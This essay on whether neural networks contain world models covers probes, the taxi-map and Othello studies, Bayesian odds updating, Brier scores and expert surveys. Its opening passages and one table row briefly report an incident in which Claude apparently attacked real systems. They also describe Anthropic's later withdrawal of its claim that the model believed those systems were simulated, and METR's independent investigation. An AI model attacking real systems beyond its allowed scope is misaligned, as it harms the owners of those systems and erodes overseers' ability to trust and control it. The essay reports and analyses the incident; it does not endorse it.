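A company has an interest in describing an incident like this as a technical fault. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked back that claim. The September assessment is more believable partly because it went against the company's interest. It contradicted Anthropic's earlier account and included an admission that testing before release had missed the problem.

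Developers can also benefit from dramatic findings. Anthropic cites the incidents as a reason to pace the development of AI, a policy it already supports. Comparing Claude with a conscious brain is also bound to attract attention. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, benefits if people believe that neural networks can be understood. Critics also have audiences, which may reward dramatic claims. These interests make independent checks more valuable, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

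Such checks are much easier with open models. Tigges and colleagues published their result about weak neurons on November 10, and inneratom-ai had tested it on 23 other models by November 28. The J-lens also works on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. But outsiders can't run the J-lens on Claude without Anthropic's help. They also can't tell whether the new findings about neurons hold for company models whose designs are secret, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

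For the Claude incidents, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access should help METR find out whether Anthropic left out anything important. To establish what Mythos 5 took to be real, METR would still need better methods for identifying a model's beliefs than Anthropic used.

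## What the cases share, and how to turn evidence into a probability

The table lists one claim from each of the eight cases. Its last column shows which of the four claims from the first section (readout, use, structure or transfer) each case mainly concerns.

| Case | Claim | Evidence people first offered | What changed later | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Text alone can't teach a model about the world | A thought experiment about an octopus | Language models learned things it seemed to rule out, and transformers turned out to track hidden states | Structure |
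| Othello | A network tracks the board, in a nonlinear form | Probes and edits | The form turned out to be linear, and local rules do at least some of the updating | Use, structure |
| Taxi routes | Networks that give good directions lack a coherent street map | A tangled map reconstructed from routes | One of three networks had an accurate map inside | Structure |
| Orbits | A network that predicts orbits hasn't learned Newton's law | Poor force predictions after fine-tuning | A probe could roughly read the force before fine-tuning, and ellipses are enough for the task | Transfer |
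| Places and dates | Llama 2 contains a map of the world | Linear probes | Word statistics reproduced much of the result | Readout |
| Self-reports | Claude can notice a concept planted in its activations | Correct reports in about 20% of trials | Open models often noticed a change but misidentified it | Use |
| Random networks | Readable features show what a network has learned | High interpretability scores | Random networks often scored about as well | Readout |
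| Developers | Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated | What Claude wrote | Anthropic withdrew the claim | Use |

In most of these cases the original measurements held up, but the conclusions people drew from them changed. We can't use the table to estimate how often claims about networks fail in general, because researchers are more likely to re-examine a famous claim than an obscure one, and more likely to publish if they find something wrong.

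### Four mistakes that keep coming back

The most common mistake is to take a model's failure as proof that it lacks a world model. *Large Language Models* (2024), which offers a framework for using these models in economics research, cites the tangled taxi map as evidence that models may not learn world models that generalise. A network with a good map could fail in the same way if it sometimes loses track of its position, though the paper's reading was natural at the time. Some people made the opposite mistake when GPT-4 correctly said that an object moves with the table under it, and took this success as proof that it had a world model.

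A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. The clearest example is the bracket networks, which kept working after researchers deleted the depth signal. Sometimes the information isn't in the network at all, because the probe has learned to compute it. Communications of the ACM describes how Charles Jin of MIT guarded against this. He trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, and used a probe to read the robot's state, such as which way it was facing. He then changed what the programming language's commands mean. If the probe had been interpreting the commands by itself, it should have adapted to the new meanings. It didn't, which suggests that the language model was keeping track of the robot's state.

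A third habit is to generalise from one network to all of them. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls the Othello work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". But Othello-GPT is a small network that has never processed a sentence, so it shows only that such learning is possible. Headlines about the taxi study drew the opposite conclusion about generative AI as a whole from just three networks. Even a claim about one architecture can be too broad, since two of the taxi networks have the same design and size but only one has an accurate map.

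Finally, people change what they mean by "world model" partway through an argument. The random-walk taxi network fails if the term means producing perfect routes, but mostly passes if it means having an accurate map and using it. The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models contain "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", alongside shallower heuristics. If he is right, "it has a world model" and "it runs on heuristics" may both be correct descriptions of the same network.

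### From evidence to odds

Writing the question down before looking at the evidence, with a specific domain, model and testable claim, helps to avoid changing it later. "Do language models understand the world?" is too vague because it leaves all three open. A more specific question is "Does the random-walk taxi network contain a largely correct map of Manhattan's streets, and use it to choose its turns?"

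Next, set a prior, which is your credence before you take the evidence into account. It is easiest to work with odds. A credence of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The following numbers for the taxi network are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose the odds that it uses an internal map start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that 90 per cent of networks that don't use an internal map would produce a tangled map like the one found in 2024, and that 30 per cent of networks that do use one would too, because a network can go wrong in other ways. The tangle is then three times as likely if the network doesn't use a map, so we multiply the odds by 1/3. They fall to 1 to 3, a probability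 of 25 per cent.

In 2026 researchers edited the taxi's encoded position, and the network chose turns as if the taxi were at the new intersection. Suppose such edits would work in 80 per cent of networks that use a map and 4 per cent of those that don't, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 3 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 3, or a probability of about 87 per cent, that this network uses a map.

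The second ratio is a likelihood ratio, so it has to compare networks that have a map with networks that don't. The experiment doesn't give that ratio directly. The edits of Beckmann and colleagues succeeded in 93 per cent of scenes, against 8 per cent when they inserted the code for a random intersection, but the ratio of those figures, about 12, compares two edits to the same network. The other two taxi networks are the nearest thing we have to the right comparison. The edits usually worked at only 15 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other. That supports a high ratio, but two networks are a tiny sample, and the failed edits are part of the reason for thinking that these networks lack a good map.

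Since the ratios are guesses, it makes sense to see what happens if they are too high:

| How strongly the tangle counts against a map | How strongly the edits count for one | After the tangle | After the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 87% |
| 3 | 10 | 25% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 40% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 40% | 87% |

Halving both ratios leaves the final answer at 87 per cent, because one piece of evidence raises the probability and the other lowers it, so the changes cancel out. The answer would drop below 50 per cent only if the edits counted for less than the tangle. The prior matters more. Someone who started at 10 per cent would end at 43 per cent, and someone who started at 90 would end at 98, which narrows their disagreement from 80 percentage points to 55.

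### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is only safe if each piece of evidence adds something new. By the end of 2024, the random-walk network had produced routes that implied a tangled map, coped poorly with the hardest detours, and often failed the compression test, which checks whether it treats two routes to the same corner alike. If each of these three results gets a ratio of 1/3, the odds drop to 1 to 27, a probability of under 4 per cent. The position edits would then raise it only to 43 per cent.

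But Beckmann and colleagues traced much of the trouble in all three tests to one fault, a weak position signal on long rides that are still far from their destination. When they moved the destination further away in steps, the compression score fell as the rate of illegal turns rose (a correlation of −0.957). Counting all three results in full therefore counts the same fault three times.

The ratio for a second result should take the first as given. Here, it is the probability of the detour failure if the network has a map, divided by the probability of that failure if it has no map. Both probabilities assume that the network has already produced the tangle. If they are 90 and 95 per cent, the ratio is about 0.95, and the detour failure barely changes the odds that the network has a map.

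Nobody knew about the shared fault in 2024, but all three tests used only the network's output, which was already a reason to suspect that they could fail for the same reason. A reasonable rule of thumb is to count the best result from each method in full, and to give further results from the same method a ratio near 1 unless they could easily have come out differently.

The rule also applies to favorable evidence. Beckmann and colleagues used the network's intersection codes to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.988, far better than the same analysis did on an untrained copy. But this result uses the same codes that had already passed the other tests, and it doesn't show that the network uses the coordinates, so it should add much less than another factor of 20.

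New evidence can also change how much old evidence counts. Once we know that this network loses track of its position on long rides, a tangle is about what we should expect even if its map is good. The ratio for the tangle then moves from 1/3 towards 1, and the final probability moves from 87 towards 95 per cent.

### Calibration when the answer never arrives

The hardest objection is that nobody can check the 87 per cent. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but we may never get such a clear answer about whether this network has a world model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and more experiments alone won't settle those.

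For questions that do resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. The score rewards people for stating what they really think. Suppose that you believe something is 70 per cent likely. If you say 70 per cent, you should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you exaggerate and say 100 per cent, you should expect 0.30.

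We can use this score on questions about internals if we replace the question that never resolves with several that do. Each of these proxies should be something that a person's view of the network makes more or less likely. For the taxi network, "will the position edits work?" is a good one. Three people with different credences in a used map, who all accept the figures of 80 and 4 per cent, should have made these forecasts:

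| Credence in a used map | Forecast that the edits will work | Brier score after they did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.85 |

The middle forecast, for instance, is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23. The person with a credence of 50 per cent did best, perhaps by ignoring the tangled map. That doesn't make ignoring evidence wise. The tangle was a fair reason for doubt that happened to be misleading, and a single question can't separate good judgement from luck. Even 20 questions are not many, because a perfectly calibrated person who gives 70 per cent to each could easily see 12 or 16 come true instead of the expected 14.

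A good proxy specifies the model, the edit or kind of input, the control and the threshold, and people must commit to their forecasts before anyone runs the experiment. One question could be whether a model will name Pierre as the state capital in at least 60 per cent of trials after researchers shift its encoded position from Kansas to South Dakota, and in fewer than 10 per cent after a random edit of the same size. A question about failures could be whether a given model will get at least 90 of 100 new problems right when an object hangs from the ceiling and barely touches a table that somebody moves.

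A person could score well on these proxies by knowing which sorts of experiment tend to succeed, without insight into what networks represent. Including experiments that people expect to fail and counting unpublished results would help. But proxies do show where a disagreement lies. If two people give the same forecasts for every experiment either can think of, and still disagree about whether the network has a world model, they disagree about what "world model" means.

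### A number, a range or no judgement

Perhaps we shouldn't answer a question this vague with a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to say there is a 54 per cent chance that the next object is toothpaste, and many philosophers would rather give a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls such imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

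Elga disagrees, and argues that a perfectly rational person always has an exact credence. Suppose you know in advance that you will be offered two bets on a claim, one right after the other. Bet A costs you $10 if the claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false. Bet B wins you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever you believe. With an exact credence you will always want at least one of them, because A is attractive below 60 per cent and B is attractive above 40. But if your credence is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, neither bet is clearly good or clearly bad, so it seems permissible to refuse each of them and miss the guaranteed $5.

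You could bet as if your credence were 45 per cent, the middle of your range. Elga replies that you would then be acting exactly like someone with a precise credence, so the range would serve no purpose.

Isaac Levi, a defender of imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people whose credences are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that the standard theory of exact credences has well-known trouble with agnosticism. The same credence of 50 per cent might come from a thousand tosses of a fair coin or from knowing nothing.

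We can also update a range on evidence. The standard method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes, is to update each probability in the range separately. If we start with 10 to 80 per cent for the taxi network's map and apply the two ratios from before, we end with 43 to 96 per cent, which is still wide but clearly higher.

Suspended judgement goes further. Levi held that it is sometimes rational "to make maximally indeterminate judgments", because any definite number would be arbitrary. John Maynard Keynes said there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability about matters such as the price of copper 20 years ahead. If we represent this attitude as a range covering everything between 0 and 100 per cent, multiplying the odds by 20 raises every number in the range, but the numbers still reach as close as you like to both ends, so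 the range stays the same. Someone who suspended judgement in this sense would therefore learn nothing from the position edits, or from any experiment like them.

It is also hard to build up a track record with ranges. Under the Brier score, forecasters who give exact credences always expect their best score from reporting what they actually believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no scoring rule can do this for imprecise credences.

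The three attitudes suit different kinds of question about networks. A forecast about a named experiment should be a number, because it will be scored. A range is a good way to show how much a conclusion depends on guessed ratios and priors. Suspended judgement is the right response to "does it have a world model?" until somebody says what that means. For the random-walk taxi network, the credence should be close to zero if a world model must produce perfect routes, and about 87 per cent if it means an internal map that the network uses. Reporting "somewhere between 0 and 87 per cent" would make a difference in definitions look like ignorance about the network.

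### What researchers believe, and how well they forecast

Surveys of experts are one possible source of priors. The survey that found language researchers almost evenly split was *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Its main results come from 327 people who had recently published in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also train on images or other data. Respondents expected the split over text-only models, guessing on average that 49 per cent would agree.

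Michael and colleagues chose not to define "understand". Many respondents complained about this, though only 3 to 5 per cent called any of the questions about understanding ill-posed. In the United States, 61 per cent of respondents agreed with the claim about text, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Both groups could read the same papers, so the gap probably comes more from definitions, background or who chose to respond than from evidence.

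Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things:

| Respondents | Models know things now: yes / no | Models could in theory: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% / 54% | 24% / 33% |
| Computer scientists | 34% / 31% | 55% / 21% |

The second row represents only about 38 people, so the difference between 34 and 31 per cent amounts to one person. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that the systems of the time were intelligent. Researchers whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to agree, perhaps because optimists choose that work or because the work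 makes people optimistic.

None of these surveys asked about internal models in any of the four senses used here. An even split among people who mean different things by "understand" is little more than a reason not to start with a probability near 0 or 100 per cent, and it is not a measured probability of 50 per cent.

Another approach is to trust people who have forecast AI well. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions for *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

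AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

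Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, but that forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. So "Almost everyone was too slow" fairly summarises Todd's 18 months, but not every benchmark in every year.

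All of these forecasts are about outcomes such as test scores, revenue and solved problems. Someone can extrapolate benchmark scores well without any view about what the weights represent. In the taxi study, two smaller networks drove better than the large one although their maps were about equally good, so a perfect forecast of driving performance would have been a poor guide to the maps. People who foresaw the progress in mathematics deserve more trust about the next benchmark, but only slightly more about internals. Similarly, the sceptic LeCun was wrong about what models would say about objects on tables, but that is only weak evidence that he is wrong about what is inside them.

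### When a decision needs the answer

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "it thinks like a human" and "it understands nothing" as opposite errors, and suggests asking which tasks a model performs reliably. For many purposes, the answer to that question is enough. Suppose a company has a model sort letters from customers, and staff check 1,000 of its decisions at random. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of checks. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the model represents customers or anything else.

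The figure holds only while the letters stay the same. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes were reliable on ordinary rides, but rarely produced a valid route once researchers replaced a tenth of their turns with random legal ones. More tests on ordinary rides would not have revealed this. Testing also becomes impractical when a failure would be rare but disastrous, because showing that a network fails less than once in a million times takes about 3 million tests without a failure. In both situations, knowing what a network represents and uses could help researchers predict where it will fail and choose which inputs to test.

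The answer can also matter when we choose how to repair a network. Suppose a firm can either retrain the taxi network completely for $50,000, which always works, or give it extra practice on long rides for $10,000, which works only if its map is already good. The practice is worth trying first if the chance of a good map is above 20 per cent (10,000 divided by 50,000). The firm should try it whether that chance is 25 or 87 per cent, so it doesn't need to look inside the network.

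If the practice costs $30,000, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The firm should then retrain if the probability is 25 per cent and try the practice first if it is 87 per cent, so an experiment that could raise the probability from 25 to 87 per cent has some value. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, the position edits have a 23 per cent chance of working. If they work, trying the practice first lowers the expected cost from $50,000 to about $36,500, a saving of about $13,500. The experiment is therefore worth up to 23 per cent of that saving, or roughly $3,100.
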